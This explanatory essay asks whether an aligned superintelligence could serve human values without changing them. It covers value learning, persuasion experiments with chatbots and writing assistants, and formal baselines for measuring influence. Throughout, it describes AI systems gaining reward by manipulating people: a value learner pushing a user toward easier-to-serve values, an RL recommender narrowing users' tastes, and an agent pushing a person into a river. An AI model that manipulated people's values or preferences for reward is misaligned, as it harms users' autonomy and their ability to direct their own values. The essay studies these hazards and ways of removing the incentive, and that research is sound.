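# Can an aligned superintelligence serve human values without influencing them?

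## The question and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in accordance with human values. Most work on it is about how to make a system follow those values at all. A smaller line of work is about what would happen if the problem were solved and a machine far more capable than any person reliably tried to do what people value. People's values would keep developing in a world that this machine largely runs, and it is not obvious that the machine could serve those values without also shaping them.

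Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher in Cambridge and a former AI engineer, put the question in this form in two posts on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the alignment debate. *The Mutable Values Problem in Value Learning and CEV* dates from around the end of 2023 and is the last post in his series *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. *What's Your P(WEIRD)?* followed on 16 February 2026. P(WEIRD) is the reader's estimate of the probability that human values will mutate beyond recognition even though alignment has succeeded.

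His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An aligned superintelligence has whatever people value as its objective. It does not simply take their word for it. It studies psychology, culture and neurology to find out, and it keeps its picture up to date, since a picture fifty years old would serve people badly.
2. What people value comes partly from their genes and partly from upbringing, culture and technology. Every healthy human gets hungry, but French and American attitudes to food differ a good deal.
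3. A superintelligence would affect all of these. Its conversation and its media could persuade people from the first day. The drugs, genetic engineering and brain implants that it made possible would later reach the inherited part as well.
4. So the AI's target moves, and the AI's own actions are among the things that move it.
5. Nothing in the objective settles which way the target ought to move. Whatever people end up wanting, the AI does well by its own lights if it then provides it.

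An AI whose goal is to serve whatever people value can keep that goal while their values change, just as someone who wants to wear the latest fashions can replace their wardrobe every year without changing that aim. A standard argument holds that a capable agent will protect its current goals, because it would do worse at them if they were altered. That argument doesn't reassure us here, because the AI can protect its goal without protecting people's current values.

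Dearnaley compares the arrangement to a self-driving car with a weather-vane on the front, programmed to drive wherever the vane points. When the car is parked, the vane points into the true wind, but once the car moves, it points into the apparent wind, which is the true wind minus the car's velocity. The faster the car goes, the more nearly the vane points straight ahead, so at high speed the car's direction depends mostly on its existing motion.

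Sailors face the same problem, but they know the boat's velocity, so they can add it back to recover the true wind. The equivalent for an AI would be to work out how human values would be developing without it, and to steer by that. Dearnaley rejects this approach. The comparison would need a society with everything that superintelligence makes possible but no superintelligence, and he strongly suspects that constructing one is "functionally impossible" (the earlier post describes several candidates and the problems with each). He adds that people would not want it anyway.

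These two claims need different support. The first is about what anyone could compute. The sailor's correction works because the boat barely affects the wind and because velocities add. An AI that took part in a culture would change what it was trying to measure, and nobody has a rule for subtracting its effect. The second claim is about what people want, and his support for it is mainly that he expects people facing a large decision about what to become to want the best advice available. An AI that did what they wanted therefore could not stay out of the decision. He presents both claims as judgements, and neither is an established result.

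In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that the target of alignment can move even without a superintelligence. An AI system's actions may influence the preferences and values by which people later judge it, which he calls performative target shift. For instance, everyday contact with AI systems might slowly make people readier to accept AI agency. If he is right, the problem is a matter of degree and has no particular starting point. Superintelligence would make the effect much larger, but it also brings the hope that such a capable system could correct for it.

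### Values, and how a machine might learn them

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. None exists, so every statement about how one would behave is an extrapolation. Conitzer points out in *Ant Aligned Humans* that such a system would probably have options that no human has thought of and that fit human concepts badly, so no one can give an example. He instead imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with ant interests, and he finds no version of the arrangement that looks completely satisfactory from the ants' side. People have no settled attitude towards options they have never conceived of, so an AI would have to choose on their behalf or explain the options to them, and the explanation would help form their attitude.

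Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, define the alignment problem as ensuring that highly capable AI systems are properly aligned with values. "Values" is the hard word in that definition. Großmann, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, lists five things that a system might follow: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. For example, Anna might ask an AI assistant to help her eat better. Her instruction is to plan this week's dinners. Her intention is to lose some weight. Her preferences show in what she picks when the assistant offers curry or salad. Her interests include her iron levels, which she knows nothing about. Her values, such as her health or her father's company at a Sunday roast, are what she cares about and would use to rank whole ways of living.

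The phrase "someone's values" is ambiguous. Vogt, in lecture slides on philosophy and AI, distinguishes the particular values a person accepts, such as justice and truth, from a whole outlook, such as a Confucian one, and from a person's conception of a good life for herself. Dearnaley mostly uses the phrase more broadly, to mean all the information needed to predict how a person ranks possible states of the world, down to habits and hobbies. But in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a December 2025 post, he suggests aligning AI with something narrower: the moral intuitions and likings that the great majority of humans share because they share genes. Under this narrower definition, much of what looks like an AI changing people's values would not count as changing them.

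Some people reject the problem because they distinguish what a person wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means, and hold that new facts and good arguments properly change only the means. If Anna cares about her health and gives up butter on learning what it does to her arteries, her values in the strict sense have not changed. The distinction is clear in theory, but people often cannot say which of their wants belong on which side, and some deliberately alter wants that feel quite basic. Dearnaley gives the example of people who pay for Ozempic, an appetite-suppressing drug, to be less hungry. A defender of the strict view can fairly answer that they do so for the sake of something they want more, but in saying this the defender concedes that a want the body treats as fundamental can be revised.

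The ambiguity also limits what experiments can show. They measure preferences and opinions because a questionnaire or a choice between two options can capture those. An AI that changes someone's opinion on butter has not necessarily changed anything that person would use to rank outcomes.

Value learning is the proposal to give an AI the goal of satisfying human values, along with the task of finding out what they are. joaolkf and RogerDearnaley, in *Value Learning*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki signed with forum names, trace the suggestion to Daniel Dewey in 2011. A designer would ordinarily give an agent one utility function, that is, one rule for scoring outcomes. Dewey's agent carries a pool of possible utility functions and assigns each a probability in the light of its history of interactions. It rates a possible history *h* by

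Σ P(*U* | *h*) · *U*(*h*), summed over every candidate *U*

which is the score of that history under each candidate, weighted by how probable the history makes that candidate. The evidence comes mostly from behaviour. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, objects that people care about far more than they can show in their actions, so that an AI must predict the rest from a limited sample.

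In that expression, *h* appears twice and includes what the AI did. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Anna values cooking and a 10 percent chance that she values only convenience. It can score 6 by serving a keen cook and 10 by serving someone who prefers ready meals, but it scores zero if it serves the wrong one. Treating Anna as a cook therefore has an expected score of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If a few months of gentle discouragement would reverse the odds, serving her ready meals afterwards would have an expected score of 0.9 × 10 = 9. With these invented numbers, and assuming that P tracks what Anna values at the end, the assistant scores higher by changing her values.

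Armstrong (2015) described this hazard early, in *Motivated Value Selection*. He wrote that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while it is learning new ones, and the old ones can give it reason to manipulate the learning process. He reports a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but acknowledges that such designs may be too restrictive. If the solution holds up, it removes a motive for influencing Anna, though an assistant without that motive can still influence her a great deal.

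### What "avoiding influence" can mean

In January, Anna wants to lose weight and has no objection to eating meat. The assistant plans her dinners, often with lentils because they are cheap and filling, and answers her questions about where food comes from. By July, she has stopped caring about her weight and thinks eating animals is wrong. Did the assistant avoid influencing her?

The assistant may well have been neutral in aim, since it never picked a recipe or phrased an answer in order to change Anna's values. It could still have changed them a great deal. Neutrality in effect requires that her values end up where they would have been under some baseline, such as the same six months with a cookbook. If Anna would still look forward to the Sunday roast after using the cookbook, then the assistant was not neutral in effect, even though it did not aim to change her values.

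An assistant can also be neutral in effect without being neutral in aim. Suppose that without an assistant, Anna would have become vegetarian under the influence of a friend she used to eat out with. Because she now cooks at home, she sees less of the friend, and in July she still eats meat. To give her the values she would have had without it, the assistant would have to persuade her to become vegetarian, which would mean influencing her values on purpose.

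Neither kind of neutrality puts Anna in charge of what she wants. If she tells the assistant in March that she wants to stop craving sugar, and it helps her do so, it has intentionally changed what she wants. It is neutral in neither sense, yet she directed the change. If it had declined out of respect for her existing tastes, she would have kept a craving she was trying to get rid of. In her series of posts *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann treats it as a failure for AI systems either to cause illegitimate value change or to prevent legitimate value change. Leaving Anna alone also doesn't put her in charge, because other people would still influence her tastes. Her six months with the cookbook would also have included six months of advertising for crisps, and an assistant that faithfully reproduced the result would reproduce the effects of that advertising.

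In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill favours a middle path on how far AI should nudge people towards virtue. Under his approach, developers could train AI systems to help users reflect on their own values without promoting a particular moral view. Such an assistant might ask Anna why she wants to eat better. The question promotes no moral view, but it could start her thinking about animals.

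Asking Anna does not settle whether the assistant did well, because her values changed between January and July. In January she would mourn the Sunday roasts, and in July she is glad to be rid of them. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, an essay on decisions that alter the person who makes them, sets out the difficulty. Whether to take an umbrella depends on how much one values staying dry. Whether to adopt a child or emigrate also depends on one's values, but those may change over time, and then it is unclear which set should decide. An assistant that aims at whatever values Anna currently has can satisfy her at both dates, so her satisfaction in July is no evidence that it left her values alone.

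Dearnaley conflates several of these standards when he writes that an AI could try not to affect people's values and could leave them to decide on changes themselves. His objection that an AI cannot know what society would be like without it does not count equally against each standard. An AI needs that knowledge to be neutral in effect, because that standard compares society with and without the AI. Neutrality in aim does not require it, and self-determination does not obviously require it either, though it may be impossible to tell whether Anna directed a change without asking what she would have done had the assistant behaved differently. So even if Dearnaley is right that the counterfactual cannot be known, an AI might still be able to leave value change to people in a sense worth having.

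Neutrality in aim is probably not that sense. It is easy for an assistant that cannot foresee the effects of suggesting lentils, but a superintelligence often could foresee them. If two meal plans would please January's Anna equally, and the system can tell that only one of them will make her a vegetarian, then it is also choosing her later values when it chooses a plan, whatever its reason. Dearnaley imagines AIs in this position asking their makers what to do with the freedom that the objective leaves them. They could toss a coin and keep their aim perfectly neutral, but Anna would have no more say than if the AI had chosen. Telling her where each plan leads and letting her choose would give her a say, though that conversation might itself change her mind.

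## What experiments show about AI's effect on opinions and values

Many experiments use the same design to measure how much a conversation with an AI changes someone's opinion. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rate the statement again. Researchers randomly assign people to either this conversation or one that is not meant to persuade, so any difference between the groups afterwards comes from either the persuasion or chance.

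### Conversations meant to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

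After talking to an AI that tried to persuade them, people agreed with its position about 13 points more than the control group did. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them, raised agreement by 8.3 points. Professional canvassers raised it by 6.9 points, and ordinary members of the public by 4.7.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much movement as accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at telling which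 persuaders had made things up.

Most of the effect did not last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. In the conversations that could be followed up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on the day to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. Still, a difference that lasts for months is hard to explain by participants saying what the experimenter wanted to hear.

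The researchers needed a control group to measure the 1.9 points, because people's views on policy drift over ten months with the news and their own circumstances. The control group lived through the same months, so the researchers could separate the effect of the conversation from everything else that happened.

The fourth experiment measured a choice instead of an opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group. Those who had talked to canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they did with it.

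*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger project, covered 707 political issues and 76,977 British adults. Again, the comparison group had no persuasive conversation. One month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original shift. In the 2026 project's follow-up, about 14 percent remained. Together the figures look like slow decay, but they shouldn't be fitted to a single curve because the two projects used different models and issues.

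The 2025 project also gives some evidence about how persuasive a more capable system might be. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computing power for training was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion, but this relation did not hold reliably among models that companies had already refined for commercial release. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently after their initial training. Telling the AI about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. However, the AI received only the person's initial opinion, a written explanation of it and some demographic and political facts. An assistant that has planned Anna's dinners for six months knows much more about her, so the result is only mildly reassuring about assistants that know their users well.

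Beliefs in conspiracy theories seem to shift more durably. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 20 percent on average and the effect lasted at least two months, according to a summary in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). An overlapping team later found a smaller drop in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), in which 955 people argued with GPT-4o over two rounds. Confidence fell by about 12 percent for conspiracy theories and about 6 percent for other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims. The effect was the same whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to an expert.

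The later experiment is weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the drop. It compared versions of the conversation and had no group that went without one. It also kept only people who started out at least 50 percent confident, and some of them would probably have given a lower number if simply asked again. It had no follow-up. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, also report a reduction and conclude that it happens despite people perceiving the chatbot as an AI.

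These are changes in factual belief, and most people would call them improvements. But the method doesn't depend on the belief being false. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others whose title says that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies. The experiments can't show which direction of change is better, so someone who wanted an AI to improve people's beliefs would have to specify that.

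### Suggestions and summaries

An AI can also shift people's opinions without arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant that offered to finish their sentences and was set up to favour one side. A control group of 507 people wrote without an assistant.

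People who used the favourable version of the assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good. In the survey that followed, 45 percent of them said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. This was a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical version produced a shift of 0.19 in the opposite direction. Both effects are small, and the researchers measured them in the same sitting as the writing task.

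Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10 percent found its suggestions unbalanced when it leaned towards their own view, and 30 percent did when it leaned the other way, so conscious persuasion probably isn't the whole explanation for its influence. The slant also appeared from the first sentence of people's posts, whereas persuasion by argument should take longer.

The experiment did not record what participants thought before they started writing. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell returned to the question in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in all. For the second, with 1,097 people, they collected opinions weeks beforehand, according to PsyPost, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Opinions moved towards the assistant's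 position, but not in the control group. Scientific American reports that opinions shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. So people don't have to accept the AI's suggestions to be influenced by them, though they may have to read them.

Warning people that the suggestions might be biased did not help in those experiments. A warning seems to work better when the AI argues openly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly gave some participants a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their minds, and found that the warning helped protect them against political persuasion. If both findings hold up, people can guard against an argument more easily than against a suggestion that finishes their sentence. That would matter for an aligned AI, which would spend far more time helping with ordinary tasks than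 debating policy.

Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and these have a similar effect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search pages on disputed public issues. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its stance than people who saw none. Placing the summary at the top of the page strengthened the effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

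People sometimes defer to an AI even about what they have just seen. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their own answer on about 33 percent of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them and on 0.3 percent of those where it agreed. This suggests that people can defer to an AI without being given an argument, though the task did not involve their values.

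In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers gave the AI a side to favor. The results therefore show what an assistant with an aim can do, and are weaker evidence about a neutral one that influences people by accident. Hackenburg and colleagues point to research on accidental influence, including a 2026 preprint by Yousefi and Madsen, *How AI chatbots shape political attitudes when they are not prompted to persuade*.

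### Ordinary conversations

Experiments put people in unusual situations, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers used language models to sort the conversations, so that no person had to read them, and checked the sorting against human ratings.

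The researchers looked for three kinds of harm: a person comes away with false beliefs, makes a value judgement that isn't authentically her own, or acts against her values. They use "values" to mean guiding principles that hold across many situations, which is close to what someone would use to rank whole ways of living. Those principles are rarely visible in a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured potential for harm, such as whether a user kept leaving moral judgements to the chatbot.

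Severe potential for harm was rare. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate for value judgements was lower but still above one in 10,000. Roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. In a typical case, someone repeatedly asked whether their partner was manipulative and accepted the AI's answer.

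The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually happened. They found signs of harm involving false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and involving actions in 0.018 percent. In some of the conversations about actions, people had sent messages the AI drafted and then wrote that it wasn't really them. The researchers found no signs of harm involving value judgements.

That null result is weak evidence. The method could catch a distorted value judgement only if the person recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed smoothly would have no more reason to complain than Anna had in July. The paper's other data, from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, seem to contain some cases, because the paper reports an approval rate for value judgements with signs of actual distortion. That rate is well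 below average.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. A company that trained its system on such ratings could therefore reward behaviour that risks harm. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the kind of model developers use to score answers during training, and found that its scores neither favoured nor penalised such behaviour much. They also found that potential for harm became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not say why, since the people giving ratings may have changed as well as the chatbot.

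The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show what these people would have believed or done without Claude. Some who asked Claude to judge their partner would otherwise have asked a friend, who might have answered just as readily.

### From a changed opinion to a changed value

Suppose a chatbot persuades Anna to support a tax on meat, and her support rises from 40 to 53. That increase doesn't show whether she learned something about farming and emissions or came to think that eating animals is wrong. To find out, a researcher would have to ask about things the chatbot never mentioned, such as leather shoes or zoos. Her views on those should also shift if her values changed, but not if she only learned a new fact about emissions.

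The political experiments give some reason to think that AI changes opinions more often by giving people new information than by changing their values. In the 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight ways of instructing the AI. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of moral values the listener already holds, did worse than the simple instruction. These results fit the view that AI mostly changes people's beliefs about how to achieve their ends, but the evidence is indirect because none of the experiments measured the ends themselves. The methods that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate, so a person could keep her values and still end up supporting something that works against them.

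Research on values may measure something narrower, such as opinions on policy. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) assigned 514 people to chatbots to test the effect of framing a subject in terms of values, then asked them to reassess their opinion on public spending. Research on moral advice comes closer to measuring values. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Landes, Francis and Everett's *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026) as evidence that AI can change a person's moral stance. A changed stance on one moral question is not a change in a person's values, but many such changes over time might amount to one.

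So a shift in opinion after a single conversation is weak evidence of lasting value change. The shift concerns one issue, and most of it is gone within a year. The researchers also paid volunteers to take part, whereas an assistant in ordinary life has to compete for people's attention with everything else they could be doing.

The fading isn't very reassuring, because Anna would talk to her assistant every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. If the part of each conversation's effect that remains simply added up, ten conversations like those in their study on one issue would leave a shift of 19 points most of a year later. The effects may not add up, because the arguments would start to repeat and people already persuaded could shift less.

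The effect may also have faded because participants returned to friends, newspapers and habits that the experiment had not changed. A superintelligence that wrote much of what people read and planned much of what they did would change those surroundings too. They might then do less to reverse its influence, or might reinforce it.

A better study of value change would ask people about many kinds of choices, repeat the questions over years, and randomly assign some people to live without the assistant. Such a study is possible while plenty of people can still do without one. Even then, the control group would live among people who use the assistant and could be influenced indirectly, and once everyone uses it, a control group would be impossible. The existing experiments largely avoid this problem because their treatments are so small. Fourteen-minute chats with a few thousand people change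 little about the rest of Britain, where the control group lives.

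## Measuring influence against a baseline without the AI system

A control group shows what people would have thought without the AI because its members didn't use it. A developer who wants to know before release how a new system will change its users has to calculate what they would have thought without it. Researchers have worked out how to do this for small systems, mostly in simulation. Their work defines "influence" exactly and shows how much the measured influence depends on the choice of baseline.

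### A formal definition

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents a person's values as a reward function, a rule that scores each possible AI action from that person's point of view. The person's cognitive state, written θ, is everything about them that affects these scores, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. When θ changes, so does the reward function, and the AI's actions can help cause that change.

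To say that an AI influenced someone, one has to say compared with what. The researchers compare it with an *inaction policy*, under which the AI is present but does nothing at every step. Anna's reward function would still change under that policy, because she has friends, gets older and sees advertising. Nobody could predict exactly how it would change, so the researchers use a probability distribution over all the paths it might take. They call this distribution the *natural reward evolution*:

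P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction policy)

An AI's policy influences Anna if it gives those paths any other distribution:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | the AI's policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction policy)

Suppose Anna has a 20 percent chance of becoming a vegetarian by July if the assistant stays idle. The assistant's meal plans influence her if they raise that chance to 60 percent or lower it to 5 percent. Her being a vegetarian in July wouldn't show whether the assistant influenced her, because she might have become one anyway. The definition also has no threshold, so a rise from 20 to 21 percent counts as influence.

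An objective is defined as creating an incentive to influence a person if every policy that scores best on it influences them, whatever the AI's reasons. For example, suppose an AI scores points only for behaving as randomly as possible. Its score doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but if random behaviour changes those preferences, the objective still creates an incentive to influence. The definition therefore specifies when an AI is neutral in its effects, but doesn't address whether it aims to be neutral.

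The word "natural" does not imply approval. The natural reward evolution includes the effect of advertising for crisps, and the researchers say that this evolution need not be perfect.

### A recommender compared with a random one

Inaction is easy to picture for an assistant but harder for a recommender system, which chooses the videos or articles people see and always has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and showing clickbait as action, though they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

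Some of the same researchers had already tried to build a baseline for this case in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). They wanted developers to be able to forecast, before anyone used a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences.

Their method starts with records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what people chose. These records don't include preferences, so the researchers train a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from her history and predict her next choice from that estimate. The better the network predicts choices, the more they trust its estimates. The method assumes that people are more likely to choose what they like more, but don't always do so.

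Researchers can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used. The network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender offers a list of items, and the simulated user picks one. That choice becomes part of her history, and the cycle repeats. The result is a forecast of how her preferences would change.

The forecast needs a baseline. Ideally, this would be how people's preferences would develop if they could see and take in everything available and had full control over the process. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers instead use a recommender that picks items at random. They call the resulting changes *natural preference shifts*.

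The distance between the two forecasts is

D = Σₜ E[ *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *n*ₜ ]

Here *x*ₜ is the item the user picks at step *t* under the new recommender, written as a list of features. Her preferences at that step are *u*ₜ under the new recommender and *n*ₜ under the random one. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives its value to someone with those preferences, and E averages over possible outcomes. So the formula takes the value of her pick under her current preferences and subtracts its value under the preferences she would naturally have developed.

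Suppose a recipe app describes dishes by their meat and bean content, and a lentil curry is all beans. After six months with the app, Anna scores beans at 6, but she would have scored them at 4 with random recipes. Each lentil curry she picks then adds 2 to the distance.

The formula can also miss a large change. Suppose Anna would score beans at 6 with or without the app, but the app has lowered her score for meat from 5 to −5. She picks only lentil curries, which have the same value under both sets of preferences, so the distance is zero even though the app has turned her against meat. The formula registers a shift only if it affects how she rates the things she picks. The researchers say other measures could easily replace theirs.

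Finally, they train a recommender that is penalised for departing from the baseline. An ordinary recommender maximises the value of the items people pick, judged by their preferences at the time. The penalised one maximises an equally weighted sum of three values for those items, judged by people's preferences at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would naturally have had.

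The researchers tested all this on simulated users. They trained the penalised recommender by reinforcement learning (a method that learns by trial and error) and compared it with two others. One was also trained by reinforcement learning, to maximise engagement over a long period, and the other considered only the next choice.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
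|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The reinforcement-learning recommender scored highest when judged by the preferences users ended up with, which it had helped to form. It had pushed most users into one narrow region of taste, where their choices were easier to predict. Its recommendations had negative value when judged by the preferences users would naturally have had. Its total score was 35 percent below the short-sighted recommender's, which was 40 percent below the penalised recommender's.

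The researchers had trained the penalised recommender to maximise this same total, so its win is unsurprising. Its performance by current preferences is more informative. It achieved about 30 percent less value by that measure than the unpenalised version.

These totals also rely on knowing the exact rules by which the simulated users' preferences changed. A real developer would have only the learned model. When the researchers used that model for training and scoring, the penalised recommender still scored higher, but the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total as 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. A developer relying on the estimate would have known which recommender was worse, but would have badly underestimated how much worse.

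The researchers also deliberately built a setting in which a recommender could gain by manipulating people, and they say not every real setting will be like that. They expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, for instance because people's beliefs about the world change. So the study shows that the calculation can be done when the assumptions hold, but it doesn't measure what any recommender in use does to people.

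### Acting on the baseline

Even if a developer has a good estimate of how Anna's values would develop without the assistant, it is unclear what the assistant should do with that estimate. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues examine several possible objectives, three of which depend on the inaction policy.

One option is to judge all the assistant's actions by the values Anna would have had if it had done nothing. At each step, the action's score is the average of the scores that her possible reward functions would give it, weighted by how likely she would have been to have each one at that point without the assistant's influence. Changing her tastes can't directly raise the score, because the calculation doesn't use her changed tastes. The standard also changes as her values would have changed without the assistant, so she isn't held to her January values forever.

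The assistant may still have to change her to do well by that standard. The researchers adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and being a poet wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he would keep the ambition, so an AI that judges by his natural values motivates him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each further step of that life at −10. The AI keeps encouraging him because the Derek who never became a poet would still approve. The objective also gives the AI no reason to help anyone reach better values than they would have reached alone.

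A stricter option forbids influence altogether. The assistant serves Anna's values at each moment as well as it can, but only through policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this objective. If a week of lentils raises Anna's chance of becoming a vegetarian by one percentage point, the assistant may not suggest them unless it also does something to lower the chance again. It would then be deliberately influencing her values, even though the net effect was zero.

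The researchers' own proposal allows influence when nobody could object to it. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function that Anna could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction policy), for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total score under θ's reward function. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without making it worse under another.

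This objective is also very cautious. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a believer. Bob now scores being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. As a believer, he would score being left alone at −100 and being shown them at 100. The two reward functions rank the options in opposite orders, so the AI does nothing, which seems right.

In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want a nudge now, but once she was energetic, she would want the trainer to nudge her even when she was tired. The researchers give this case the same numbers as Bob's, so the AI leaves Diana on the sofa, though many people would want it to nudge her. A rule that uses only the scores and the natural evolution has to treat Bob and Diana alike. To treat them differently, someone has to decide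 which changes are good, a judgement the baseline was supposed to make unnecessary.

The objective can also be too permissive. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. The objective allows this because all of his possible reward functions give drinking two units a higher score than drinking one. But Charlie is now anxious and misses his new target, and he rates his situation at −5, down from −1. The researchers mark this outcome as hard to assess. It can happen because their reward functions score the AI's actions and the consequences, but can't directly represent a wish not to be changed, which they list as a limit of their formalism.

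### Removing the incentive instead

All three objectives need an accurate account of how people would develop without the AI. A developer could instead aim only to make sure that the AI gains nothing by changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show how to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.

They use causal influence diagrams, which Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, had used to work out what an AI has reason to control. Such a diagram has arrows running from the AI's decision, through the parts of the world it affects, to its reward. A simple one for a news recommender would have two routes:

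- recommendation → whether the user comes back → clicks
- recommendation → the user's preferences → clicks

The recommender's reward is the number of clicks. In the simplest diagrams, which have a single decision, an AI can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a route from the decision to the reward. People's preferences lie on such a route, so the recommender may gain by changing them. Its developers are happy for it to earn clicks by giving good service that brings people back, and object only to it earning clicks by changing people's preferences.

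Recommendations do affect people, but the calculation that trains the AI can exclude any clicks gained by changing them. To score a possible recommendation, the training program calculates how many clicks it would bring if the user's preferences had developed as they would under some default behaviour. A recommendation that made the user easier to please would then earn nothing extra, because the program counts her clicks as if she had not changed.

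Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the AI takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the AI takes the short way, because it still responds to the world as it is. Similarly, a recipe app could adapt when Anna becomes a vegetarian without having had a reason to make her one.

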